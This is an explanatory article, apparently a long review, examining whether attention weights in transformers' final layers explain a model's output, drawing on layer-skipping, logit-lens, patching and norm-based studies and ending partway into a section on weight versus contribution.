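# Attention weights in the final layers of transformers and whether they explain a model's output

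## What an attention weight is and what people infer from it

Attention weights are numbers that a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current large language models, computes while it processes a text. Each weight lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much one place in the text draws on another. Researchers have often used the weights to explain why a model produced a given output, because they are easy to extract and correspond to readable words. One common method is to take the weights from the last layers, list the words that received the most weight, and conclude that those words shaped the output. Researchers studying emotion then treat a list full of emotion words as evidence that the feelings in a message drove the reply.

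To identify the assumptions behind this natural-sounding inference, one has to know how the network processes a text and where in that process it computes the weights.

### From text to prediction

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or special markers, such as one for the beginning of the text. It replaces each token with a vector, a list of usually hundreds or thousands of numbers, and from then on computes only with vectors. Each token's position in the sequence has one vector that the layers keep adding to, which researchers call the residual stream.

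Suppose someone types "I am scared and my sister is angry about the move." At the start, the vector at the position of "scared" holds the model's stored entry for that token and, in some models, information about its position in the text. Each layer then has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025), a study of emotion inside language models, describes each part as adding its own update to the residual stream. The feed-forward network (often called an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) handles one position at a time, computing a new vector from the one already there and adding the result to it. Attention is the only part of a standard transformer that carries information from one position to another, so any information about the sister in the vector at "angry" got there through attention.

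In models that write text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. After the last layer, the model uses the running vector at the final position to compute a probability for every token that could come next. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI agents, points out that this vector can hold information from the whole preceding text, not only the last token, which makes it reasonable to predict from it. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again.

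### The formula for a weight

Attention runs in several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. At each position, a head multiplies the running vector by three of these matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The queries and keys determine the weights, and each position passes on its value vector.

Take position $i$ as the query position, the one that is doing the reading. The head compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every position $j$ that it may draw on. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products, which gives a large number when the vectors are long and point in similar directions. The head divides this by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key, because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries. A function named softmax then turns the scores into shares:

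$$A^{(h)}_{ij}=\frac{\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp\left(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

Here $h$ is the head. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum over all positions up to $i$ makes the weights for one query position sum to 1. An attention weight is therefore relative. More weight on one token leaves less for the others, and a weight of 0.2 is close to an even split in a text of six tokens but far above it in a text of six hundred. The head also has to distribute all its attention at every step, and much of it often goes to an attention sink, a token (usually the first) that receives much attention whatever its meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) links these sinks to unusually large internal activations.

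*The Token Not Taken* works through an example with the words "refund", "order" and "please". The final position, "please", gives about 30.9 percent of its weight to "refund", 44.0 percent to "order" and 25.1 percent to itself. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, the ratio between two weights depends on the difference between their scores. "Order" gets 1.42 times the weight of "refund", so its score was higher by the natural logarithm of 1.42, or about 0.35.

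With the weights settled, the head forms a weighted average of the value vectors:

$$o^{(h)}_i=\sum_{j\le i}A^{(h)}_{ij}\,v^{(h)}_j$$

Another learned matrix maps this average back to the length of the residual stream. The layer sums the results of all its heads and adds the total to the running vector at position $i$. The tutorial stresses that the attention output is an internal step. The model predicts from a vector produced by many such layers and heads, with feed-forward computations in between.

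Heads in the same layer can behave quite differently. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) recorded the attention weights in the first layer of a language model at position 500 of ordinary web text. One head gave high weights to the nearest tokens, while another gave most of its weight to position 500 itself. So "scared" receives a separate weight from every head, in every layer, at every position that can attend to it.

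### From millions of weights to a short list

In a text of 100 tokens, where each position attends to itself and every earlier position, one head produces 5,050 attention weights. A model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces more than five million. That is too many for a person to read, so people summarize them by listing the most attended tokens.

The researcher runs the text through the model and stores the weights. They discard all layers but the last, or average over the last few. Then they average over the heads of the layer,

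$$\bar A_{ij}=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}A^{(h)}_{ij},$$

where $H$ is the number of heads. This leaves a single table with a row for each query position and a column for each token. Next they choose a row. A frequent choice is the last position, since the model predicts the next token from there; another is to add up the rows of all the tokens in the model's answer. They rank the tokens by the numbers in that row, keep the $k$ highest, and count how many belong to the kind they care about, usually with the help of a word list or a classifier. The result is a top-k count.

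For the message about the move, suppose the five tokens with the highest attention weights at the last position are the beginning-of-text marker, "scared", "angry", "move" and the full stop. Two of these are emotion words. A researcher who follows the usual reading would say that fear and anger strongly influenced what the model wrote next.

### The practice in published work

*Structured Self-Attention Weights Encode Semantics in Sentiment Analysis* (2020) traced attention through several layers of transformers that classified sentiment, then compared the accumulated scores with a lexicon that rates how positive or negative words are. The most positive and most negative words had the highest scores. A ranking based on gradients, which estimate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input, did not show this pattern, and the paper took the difference as a sign that attention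 has some use of its own. The difference could also count against attention, because a match with the lexicon shows that the scores track emotional meaning but not whether the classifier relied on those words.

In *From Adoption to Adaption*, Zhou, Lu and Ai (2024) used attention weights to study what six newly released emojis meant to the people who used them on Twitter. They trained RoBERTa, an older transformer that reads in both directions and classifies text rather than generating it, to predict which of the new emojis, if any, a tweet had contained. RoBERTa makes its prediction from the last-layer vector of a special marker at the start of the text, so they took the last-layer attention between that marker and each word and averaged it over the heads. For each emoji, they averaged each word's score over the tweets for which the model had predicted that emoji and kept the ten words with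 the highest averages.

Many of the words on the lists seem to fit their emojis. The top words for the magic wand include "magic", "wish", "magician" and "wizard", and those for the coin include "billion", "token" and "money". Both lists also include "follow" and "hours", and the list for the smiling face with a tear starts with "same", "its", "so" and "me", before "no" and "why". Zhou and colleagues themselves marked the words they found similar in meaning to the emoji. That may be good enough for their purpose, which was to learn which words an emoji is used with. But they also make a claim about the model when they introduce attention scores as "a well-studied interpretability method" for finding the tokens that matter to its decision.

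Some researchers treat the ranking as so standard that they use it as the method to beat. Dai, Long and colleagues (2025), in *GraphGhost*, propose their own way of tracing which tokens a model uses when it reasons through a problem, and they needed something to compare it with. Their attention baseline averages the weights over all heads in the final layer and gives each input token $i$ the score

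$$S_i=\sum_{j\in\text{Answer}}\bar A_{ji},$$

the total attention that it receives from all tokens of the generated answer. They kept the highest-scoring tokens, gave the model a prompt made of those alone, and had another language model judge whether the answer still meant the same. On two sets of arithmetic word problems the attention ranking preserved the answer about as well as a random choice of tokens. A baseline seldom gets as much care as the method it competes with, so this is no verdict on every attention-based ranking, though it does concern exactly the recipe at issue.

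Other work relies on the idea that the last layers combine information from earlier ones. Chen, Shang and Wang (2025), in *Bridging resource gaps in cross-lingual sentiment analysis*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on reviews in eleven languages and examined its attention to understand why it classified sentiment so well. They show one head each from layers 0, 10 and 24. In layer 0 the weight falls mainly on function words such as "the" and "with". In layer 10 words such as "dishonest" and "regretted" receive more, and in layer 24 "dishonest" is strongly linked to "receptionists" and "regretted" to "stay". They conclude that early layers handle sentence structure and that higher layers "consolidate the final emotional judgment". They chose the three heads from more than a thousand for their distinct roles, so the heat maps illustrate this account but can do little to test it. The word "final" is also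 imprecise, because seven of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers come after layer 24.

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ssToken*, give a fuller argument for preferring deeper layers. Their method selects which tokens in a training answer a model should learn from. One of its two signals is the total attention an answer token gives to the prompt, averaged over the heads of one layer. They score the attention a token gives rather than the attention it receives because more positions can attend to an early token than to a late one. When they compared early, middle and deep layers, deeper ones generally gave better results. To explain this, they cite earlier research reporting that shallow layers capture syntax and local patterns, while deep layers capture abstract meaning and task-relevant information. Their test measured how well models performed after training on the selected tokens, not whether those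 tokens had determined any particular output.

Two recent studies of emotion analyze attention with more elaborate statistics. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label*, Reichman, Avsian and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B passages in different emotional tones and asked factual questions about them. Without further training, the model answered 48 percent correctly for neutral passages and 31 percent for angry ones. They call attention "the primary mechanism by which a model allocates representational focus across tokens", and they compare emotions by averaging attention maps over the final layers. In a separate analysis, a classifier given only summary features of the attention, averaged over all layers, identified a passage's emotion with 86 percent accuracy, so attention clearly varies with emotional tone. But the features describe properties such as how far attention reaches and how concentrated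 it is, and Reichman and colleagues mostly describe their relationship to right and wrong answers as a correlation.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) comes closer to counting emotion words, but uses an average instead of a count. At each step of a model's reply, it separately measures the attention to the beginning-of-text marker, to system instructions and formatting, to the user's message, and to what the model has already written. Within the user's message, it computes an enrichment ratio, which is the mean attention per emotion-related token divided by the mean attention per other token. A ratio of 2 means that an emotion-related token gets twice as much attention on average, however many tokens there are of each kind. The paper identifies emotion-related tokens by their internal vectors at layer 11 instead of by a word list, and it tracks the ratio through the layers instead of only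 in the last ones, as is usual.

### Four premises

The simple form of the practice, a count of emotion words among the most attended tokens of the last layers, supports a conclusion about the output only with the help of some further claims. Researchers rarely write them down. Spelled out, they are these:

1. Later layers synthesize earlier information. Synthesis means combining information from several tokens or earlier results into something new. If early layers prepare the pieces and the last layers put them together, then the attention of the last layers is the place to look for what went into the output. Chen and colleagues rely on a claim of this sort when they write of consolidation.

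2. A position in a late layer still stands for its word. The computation yields weights on positions, and the researcher reports words. To get from one to the other, the vector at the position of "scared" must still mainly represent "scared" after all the earlier layers have added to it.

3. The weight measures that word's contribution. A contribution is how much a token changes some stated quantity, for example a layer's output vector or the probability of the answer. On this premise a token with a weight of 0.2 contributed more than one with 0.05, and on a strong reading four times as much.

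4. A count of such words measures their influence on the output. Here the claim moves from single words to a kind of word. If six of the ten most attended tokens are emotion words in one text and two in another, emotion influenced the first output more than the second.

The premises are largely independent of one another. A weight could measure exactly how much a position passed on, but if most of that came from other words, the list would name the wrong word. Or every word on the list could have contributed just as its weight indicates, and the count could still mislead because some of them pushed the answer in opposite directions. Only the claim about synthesis gives the reason for looking at the last layers rather than the middle ones.

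## Whether later layers synthesize information or refine a prediction

The premise that later layers synthesize earlier information conflates three claims: that later layers hold more abstract information than early ones, that they build something new from the results of earlier layers, and that they read from other tokens. Any of these can hold without the others. For example, a layer can make a vector more abstract using only its feed-forward network, which takes no input from other positions. A layer can also read from another position only to copy a word.

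If the last layers hardly use the information that attention brings in from other tokens, a list of their most attended tokens cannot reveal much about the output, however abstract the vectors have become. Yet the research that people cite as evidence that later layers synthesize information is mostly about abstraction. Qin and colleagues, for example, cite such research when they prefer deep layers for selecting training tokens.

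### Abstraction peaks before the end

The view that layers progress from form to meaning comes largely from a 2019 paper by Tenney, Das and Pavlick, *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*. BERT is the predecessor of RoBERTa and also reads in both directions. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal vectors, to find the depth at which each property became readable. Parts of speech became readable first, then sentence structure, then who did what to whom, and then which expressions refer to the same person or thing.

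A probe can show that a vector encodes a property, but not that the layer computed the property or did so by attending to other tokens. Text-generating models also differ from BERT because their final vector at every position is used to predict the next token, which is often "the" or a comma.

Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, found signs of this in Llama models. They wrote prompts about the chemical elements and trained probes to read an element's group, its column in the periodic table, from the vector at the last position. When the prompt asked for the atomic number, the probe could still read the group in the early and middle layers, but did much worse in the later ones. The group also became harder to read in the late layers when the prompt asked for it in the form of a question. They attributed this to the model preparing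 a reply that starts with a word such as "The". The late layers seem to lose facts that the next token doesn't need, so the claim about abstraction is roughly right for the first half of a model but doubtful for the final layers.

### How much the second half adds

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) ran the most thorough test of whether later layers build on earlier results, in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten random examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems. They chose math because earlier studies had found it the most sensitive to changes to the layers. If late layers do build on earlier results, the effect should appear in math problems.

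They began with the size and direction of what each layer adds to the residual stream. Suppose the running vector at some position is (3, 4), which has length 5, and a layer adds (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The relative size of the update is 0.1. For the direction they used cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(u,h)=\frac{u\cdot h}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

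The cosine similarity here is 1 because the update points in the same direction as the running vector and strengthens it. An update of (−0.3, −0.4) would give −1 and erase some of the running vector. An update of (−0.4, 0.3) would give 0 because the layer would have added something in a new direction.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the relative size of the updates stayed fairly steady through the first half of the layers, then dropped sharply around the middle. The drop was steeper for attention than for the layers as a whole. Part of the drop is expected, because the running vector grows as layers add to it, so an update of constant length changes its direction less and less. Weight decay, a common training technique that keeps a model's learned numbers small, also discourages later layers from compensating with larger updates. But the vector's growth can't fully explain the drop, because growth is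 gradual and the drop was sudden.

The cosine similarity changed sign at the same depth, the middle of the network. The first layer wrote in nearly new directions, the next few mostly strengthened existing features, and the rest of the first half mostly erased them. Layers in the second half mostly strengthened existing features. This fits refinement better than synthesis, but Csordás and colleagues note that the measure doesn't reveal new features that a layer writes while also strengthening or erasing old ones.

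The size and direction of a layer's update don't show what depends on it, so the researchers also skipped layers. They ran a prompt normally, ran it again with one layer left out, and measured how much the updates of all later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed these updates noticeably, while skipping one in the second half hardly changed them. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers build on one another's results. However, skipping a late layer changed the final probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. Late layers therefore matter a good deal for the next token, but they seem to contribute to it independently of one another.

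In a second version, they skipped the layer only at positions up to a randomly chosen point in the text and measured the effect on the positions after it. Skipping a layer in the second half now had almost no effect on computation at those later positions, except for a few layers at the very top, and it affected predictions there much less than skipping a layer in the first half. Later positions therefore make little use of what a late layer computes at an earlier position, such as that of "scared".

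The experiment leaves open whether late layers read from other positions. Leaving out layer 60 at "scared" removes only what layer 60 added there. The vector still carries everything the first half of the layers added, and a late attention head at the last position could read that.

### The logit lens

If the second half isn't composing, it needs some other job, and Csordás and colleagues looked for one with the logit lens. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced this technique in 2020. It takes the output matrix, with which the model normally computes its prediction after the last layer, and applies it earlier, as though the remaining layers added nothing:

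$$\tilde p_{l}=\mathrm{softmax}\left(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_{l})\right)$$

Here $h_l$ is the running vector at the last position after layer $l$, LN is the model's final normalization, which rescales the vector, and $W_U$ is the output matrix. If the lens ranks "sorry" first at layer 60 of 80 and the model writes "sorry", the last twenty layers did not change the top choice.

On Llama 3.1 70B, the early readings had little in common with the final prediction. From around the middle of the model, the distance between the two probability distributions fell, and the overlap between their five most likely tokens rose steeply. This started at about the depth where the updates shrank, the cosine similarity changed sign, and skipping layers stopped mattering for later positions. Csordás and colleagues concluded that the second half of the model mostly makes incremental updates that refine the prediction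 for the current token.

Four measures that change at the same depth are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. Still, ten math problems are a small sample, and for the skipping experiments the paper reports the largest effect found over prompts and positions, not a typical one. The relative size of the updates also grew again in the last few layers, which makes it harder to dismiss the final layers entirely. People usually pick these layers when they list the most attended tokens, and results for the second half as a whole describe them poorly.

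Llama 3.1 8B and 405B behaved much like the 70B model, and so did Qwen 3 8B and 14B, though less clearly. In Qwen 3 32B, however, the early layers seemed to accumulate information at each position without using one another's results from earlier positions. Integration across the text began only at around layer 40, and one layer moved most of the information. In at least this model, then, a fairly late stage does combine what earlier layers prepared. But layer 40 of 64 is well short of the end, and the late layers had the same weak effect on later predictions as in the other models.

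### Larger, newer and reasoning models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated these tests on Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, including versions trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 to write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They found no sign that these reasoning models use their late layers for more complex computation, and no consistent shift toward later layers on harder problems, up to high-school competition math. They suggest that reasoning models do better because they write more steps, not because they compute more deeply at each one.

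The start of refinement can be located only loosely, because it depends on the measure. Hu and colleagues defined the turning point as the layer at which the cosine similarity turns positive, the layer at which the distance between the logit-lens reading and the final distribution falls below half its maximum, or the layer at which the overlap in the top five tokens passes 0.3. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, these definitions gave layers 46, 57 and 59 of 64, respectively. By the last two, the prediction takes shape only in about the last tenth of the network. The measures can also be unreliable. For the smallest reasoning model, the distance measure put the turning point at layer 1 on GSM8K but at layers 20 and 24 on two other tasks, an instability that Hu and colleagues acknowledge.

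Curth, Lawrence and colleagues partly disagree in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026). They suspected that averaging over many tokens and loosely graded tasks had hidden real differences. They gave models of up to 14 billion parameters short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", and had them complete a sentence about how two of the people are related. The task gets harder with more family links between the two people, and the answer is always a single token.

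The researchers followed information through the layers with patching, which copies an internal vector from one run of the model into another. They changed one relation in a story so that the model's answer changed. Then they restored the vector from the original story at one position in one layer and checked whether the original answer returned. If restoring the vector at the changed word no longer brings back the original answer, the information has already moved on from that word, and if restoring the vector at the last position is enough, the information has arrived there.

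In longer stories, models that had not been trained on the task used more layers to combine information across tokens, which supports synthesis. But the extra layers came mainly from starting earlier. Information left the changed word at an earlier layer, and in the simpler stories it also began to reach the last position earlier, which left more layers for refinement. Only models trained on the task also finished combining information later when the chain was longer. Curth and colleagues had at most 30 stories per setting, so the finer patterns may not be reliable, but nothing in them suggests that models without this training rely on the final layers for hard problems.

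In every model, family words dominated the logit lens readings from about two-thirds of the way up. In the final layers of almost all the models, the probability of these words dipped and spread over other tokens. Curth and colleagues suggest that the last layers may be correcting overconfidence. The drop was most striking in Phi-4-Reasoning. On stories with ten links, it had up to 50 percent of the answers right in the intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the output, where the most probable token was often a blank line, "\_\_\_". They suspect that the model needed a format they hadn't used. Whatever the reason, it would have been a mistake to treat the last layers as where this model put the story together, because many correct answers were lost there.

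### Refinement can still decide the answer

Late layers can change a prediction more than the word "refinement" suggests. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung et al., 2025) traced predictions through four models of up to 8 billion parameters. It used the tuned lens, which applies a correction learned separately for each layer before decoding with the output matrix. The plain logit lens skips this correction and can mislead in early and middle layers, because their vectors may encode information in a different form from the one the output matrix is suited to decode.

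In Pythia-6.9B, more than three quarters of the first-layer guesses came from the ten most frequent tokens in the language, and about 80 percent of those guesses changed by the final layer. On tasks with fixed options, the model moved the valid options to the top of its ranking in roughly the first half of the layers and chose between them in the second half. In sentiment classification, one of these tasks, "positive" remained the favored option, on average, until the last layer.

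An intervention by Gupta and colleagues supported the division into two stages. They took the vector that the model had formed at a given layer while classifying sentiment and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice exam question. The model still replied with A, B, C or D when they did this at an early layer, but at a late layer it replied with "positive" or "negative", the labels from the sentiment task.

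Evidence that a model chooses between "positive" and "negative" in its final layers is about the best reason in the literature for emotion researchers to study those layers. But attention may not be what makes the choice. The vector at the last position may already contain everything needed by then, and the feed-forward networks could make the choice without more information from other tokens.

Studies that remove layers have had mixed results. Csordás and colleagues cite a study by Gromov and colleagues, who removed half of a model's layers with little loss on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge, but harmed the model's math. They also cite Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, who found that models tolerate skipping a layer or swapping two neighboring layers almost anywhere except at the beginning and the end. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*,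 Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed that the effect of removing layers depends heavily on the test. When they scored Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on MMLU by the probability of given answers, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models wrote out their answers, removing middle and deep layers also did substantial damage.

They then removed single attention heads from layer 35 of Qwen3-8B, its last layer. Most removals had little or no effect on GSM8K accuracy, but removing certain heads lowered it by about 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. A few heads in the last layer can evidently be indispensable for a long written answer. The result also counts against averaging over all the heads in a layer, as the usual method does, because the average mixes the few important heads with many that have little effect.

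### Whether the last layers need to read

Measuring how much late layers depend on other tokens requires interfering with the information they receive from those tokens. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024), in *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, did this before most of the work above, on four models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. They left the current position alone and altered all earlier ones from a chosen layer upward, then looked for the layer from which this stopped doing harm.

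They tried four kinds of interference. In the first, they replaced the vectors at all earlier positions with random ones of the same length, leaving no useful information there for later attention to retrieve. In the second, they froze the earlier positions, so every higher layer used the vectors as they stood at the chosen layer. In the third, they swapped a single word. For example, in the question "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the vectors at "Italy" with those the model had computed for "France" in another prompt. In the fourth, they skipped attention and kept only the feed-forward networks.

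These interventions test different things. If a model still performs well after the other positions are frozen, that only shows that those positions needed no further processing. The model may still read from them through the final layer. Substituting random vectors or skipping attention tests whether the model needs to read from them.

On 194 questions about capital cities, the models still performed well with freezing from about the middle of their 32 layers, and with random vectors or skipped attention from somewhere between layers 20 and 25. The effect of the country swap depended just as sharply on the layer. The model answered "Paris" when the swap was made lower down, but still answered "Rome" when it was made in the top third. By then the last position had evidently received the information it needed from "Italy", so a high attention weight on that word in layer 30 would not have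 affected the answer.

Other tasks were less tidy. The table gives the layer, out of 32, from which each kind of interference no longer did noticeable harm.

| Interference | Capitals | One-digit arithmetic | Questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier positions frozen | about 16 | 16 | about 20 (Llama2-7B), 25 (Yi-6B), 30 (Mistral-7B) |
| Earlier positions random | 20–25 | only the last tenth of the layers | 25–27 (Llama2-7B); never fully in the other two |
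| Attention skipped | 20–25 | never | 27 (Llama2-7B); never fully in the other two |

For the arithmetic exercises, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz gave Llemma-7B, a model trained for math, sums and differences such as "1+2+3=". Skipping the late attention layers reduced its performance to chance, no matter how late the skipping started. They suggest that every token is critical in arithmetic, so the model has to keep attending through the final layers. Mistral-7B is the other clear exception. On SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase from a given paragraph, it matched its normal performance only when they froze the earlier positions from layer 30 onward, which left almost no layers frozen. Random vectors also hurt two of the three models in summarizing news articles, even in the top layers.

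A later experiment casts doubt on the explanation for arithmetic. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, had Llama-3-8B add numbers of up to three digits and switched off attention from a chosen layer to the end. Without attention in layers 18 to 32, the model still solved at least 99.9 percent of the sums it had solved before. When Yan also switched off attention in layer 17, the model solved almost none of them. Yan also replaced the vector at the last position with the one from a different sum. When this was done at layer 17 or later, the model always gave the answer to the other sum, while replacing the vectors at all the other positions had almost no effect.

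So arithmetic doesn't always require late attention. Differences between the models may explain the different results. Even without interference, Llemma solved only about 80 percent of the two-number exercises and half of the three-number ones, whereas Llama-3-8B solved about 99 percent of its sums. Perhaps a model that struggles with a task completes it in later layers and less robustly, though nobody has tested that on these two models. Yan's result also covers only sums that the model writes as a single token.

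A similar shift appears in tasks about months, weekdays and clock times. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics* (2026) intervened separately on features of the input and features of the output, and reports that the input features had their larger effects in earlier layers and the output features in later ones. The depth at which the output features overtook the input features differed by no more than 2.5 percent of the model's depth across the three tasks.

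### When late attention does the work

The most recent evidence complicates the account in which the model reads first and refines afterwards. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a very simple kind of reading, copying a name from a prompt such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" The experiments used Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, with 100 names and five prompt templates.

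One experiment let the last position attend to the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 neighboring layers. The model never produced the name when the window was in the first half of its layers. It did when the window was in the second half, where two groups of layers stood out, one around layer 20 and one at the very end. Another experiment blocked attention to the name only within a window of eight layers. Blocking it in the first half did little or no harm. Failures were most common when the same two groups were blocked, while blocking the layers between them, around layer 24, rarely mattered.

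That is nearly the opposite of the result for Italy and France, but both can be right. To answer "Rome", a model has to look up a fact about Italy, and it can bring that fact to the last position early and then stop using the word "Italy". To answer "Einstein", it has to reproduce the token itself rather than look up a fact. This difference would also explain some of the mixed results in Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's experiments. Answers to SQuAD questions are phrases from the paragraph, and summaries borrow heavily from the article, so late layers would be expected to keep attending to the text in those tasks. This explanation is a guess based on results from different models, but it fits more of the evidence than a general rule about late layers does.

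It also suggests that "scared" might get a lot of attention in the last layers because the reply may be about to repeat the word, as in "It makes sense that you're scared." Removing that attention would then affect the next token. This would show that the attention influenced the choice of that word, which is a much weaker claim than that fear shaped the reply.

There is also some support for focusing on the last position's row of the attention table. *Probe and Skip* (2026), which looks for ways to reduce the computation models need for long texts, stopped attention in the deep layers from updating nearly all positions. Accuracy hardly changed as long as attention still updated the last position, but it fell significantly when that update was stopped too. This agrees with what Csordás and colleagues found when they skipped late layers for earlier tokens, and it means that most rows of a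 late attention table describe attention that could be removed with little effect on accuracy.

### Reading integration off the attention map

All these experiments change something and look at the output. Some studies instead infer what late layers do from the attention weights. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divided question tokens into punctuation (including the beginning-of-text marker), conceptual words such as "popular" and "Japan", and functional words such as "what" and "the". It then measured how LLaMA 2-7B distributed attention among these groups when producing the first token of its answer.

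Punctuation received the most attention in layers 0 to 4. Attention shifted toward the conceptual words in layers 5 to 16, away from them in layers 17 to 27, and back toward them in the last four layers, 28 to 31. Wu and colleagues think the final rise suggests that the model may revisit the key words before it answers. That would fit well with the practice of listing the most attended tokens, since content words gain weight in the layers that people look at.

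But Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also intervened on LLaMA 2-7B, and found that it no longer needed the content of earlier positions by layer 27 at the latest, both for questions about capital cities and for those from SQuAD. Attention returned to content words in the same layers where the model could do without them. Nobody has measured both the attention weights and the model's dependence on earlier positions on the same questions, so the two findings might still be compatible. However, Wu and colleagues' own intervention points the same way as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz's. They blocked attention to each group of tokens at each stage while the model chose the most plausible continuation of a text, and blocking it in the early layers hurt performance most.

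Lei and Cooper offer a plainer example of inference from attention weights. Before their probing experiments, they averaged Llama-3-8B's attention over all heads for prompts like "In the periodic table of elements, the group of magnesium is". In the middle layers, the word "is" attended strongly to the element and the attribute. In later layers, its attention looked more even, which they interpreted as a move toward "integrating broader context".

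Attention in late layers may be spread evenly, but it doesn't follow that those layers integrate information. The weights could be even because a head is gathering information from the whole sentence, or because no token is especially relevant to the head, since the weights must sum to 1 regardless. Preferring the first explanation requires assuming that late attention weights reflect information the model uses. When someone cites "late layers integrate" to justify a list of attended tokens, the argument is circular, because that assumption is what the claim is supposed to establish.

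The map is harder still to interpret because Lei and Cooper report that the later layers, apart from the final one, had both a more even spread and lower entropy. Entropy normally rises as weights become more even. Four tokens with a weight of 0.25 each have an entropy of 2 bits. If one token gets 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits, although the other three are perfectly even among themselves. Both findings might therefore hold if one token, perhaps an attention sink at the beginning, takes nearly all the weight and the rest share the remainder evenly. If so, very little of the late layers' attention went to the sentence itself. Lei and Cooper call this analysis preliminary, and their main conclusions rest on other evidence.

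The terms in this literature are loose enough to describe almost any attention pattern. Wu and colleagues describe falling attention to content words as consolidation and rising attention as a final alignment. Lei and Cooper describe evenly spread attention as integration. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz use "consolidate" for a stage in which the model barely needs attention to other tokens. Some researchers instead leave out the last layers. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) excludes the final two from its attention maps on the grounds that they reflect the model forming its output and not the reasoning before it. It bases this on earlier work and adds that its main result doesn't depend on the choice.

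An intervention would avoid this circular reasoning with little extra work. A researcher who wants to use the last four layers can switch off their attention on the same prompts and see whether the replies change. The test would show that the weights have nothing to explain in Yan's sums but do in He and colleagues' names, where the researcher would still have to find out how much each attended token contributed.

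## How an attention weight differs from a contribution

The third premise is that a word's attention weight measures its contribution. Switching off attention can show that a model depends on information from other tokens, as it does when it copies a name. But a head combines the information from all those tokens into one vector before adding it to the residual stream, so measuring each token's contribution requires splitting that vector up. This takes only simple algebra within a single head, which makes that the fairest place to test the premise.

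### The weight is one of two factors

A head averages value vectors and then multiplies the average by a learned matrix, $W_O^{(h)}$. Both steps are linear, so the result would be the same if the head mapped each value vector first and averaged afterwards:

$$W_O^{(h)}o_i^{(h)}=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}^{(h)}f_j^{(h)},\qquad f_j^{(h)}=W_O^{(h)}v_j^{(h)}$$

The output is a sum with one term per token, and each term is the attention weight $A_{ij}^{(h)}$ times the transformed value vector $f_j^{(h)}$. The formula allows a token with a high weight to have a short transformed value vector.

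Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring the length of the whole term:

$$\left\lVert A_{ij}^{(h)}f_j^{(h)}\right\rVert=A_{ij}^{(h)}\left\lVert f_j^{(h)}\right\rVert$$

They call this norm-based analysis, because "norm" is the mathematical word for a vector's length. An example with made-up numbers shows what difference it can make. Suppose a head reads from three tokens:

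| Token | Attention weight | Length of transformed value vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 |
| "the" | 0.20 | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| "devastated" | 0.10 | 2.0 | 0.20 |

The first token has seven times the weight of "devastated", but "devastated" adds a vector nearly six times as long. Ranking the tokens by the length of the vector each one adds reverses their ranking by attention weight, which puts "devastated", the only emotion word, last.

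The three products add up to 0.295, and "devastated" accounts for 68 percent of that sum, but not necessarily 68 percent of the head's output. The products are lengths, and lengths add up only when the vectors point in the same direction. If the vector for "the" pointed the opposite way from the vector for "devastated", the head's output would be shorter than the contribution from "devastated" alone.

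### How much the lengths vary in trained models

How often this happens depends on how much the lengths differ. Kobayashi and colleagues measured them in BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. In an average head, the standard deviation of the lengths was a moderate 22 percent of their mean. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

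Weight and contribution differed most for the separator, a marker that BERT expects after each passage. Clark and colleagues had reported earlier that the separator receives very large weights and that changing those weights doesn't affect BERT's predictions. Norm-based analysis explains both findings. The more weight a head gave the separator, the shorter the separator's transformed vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69), so little information came through. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so weight and length varied more or less independently.

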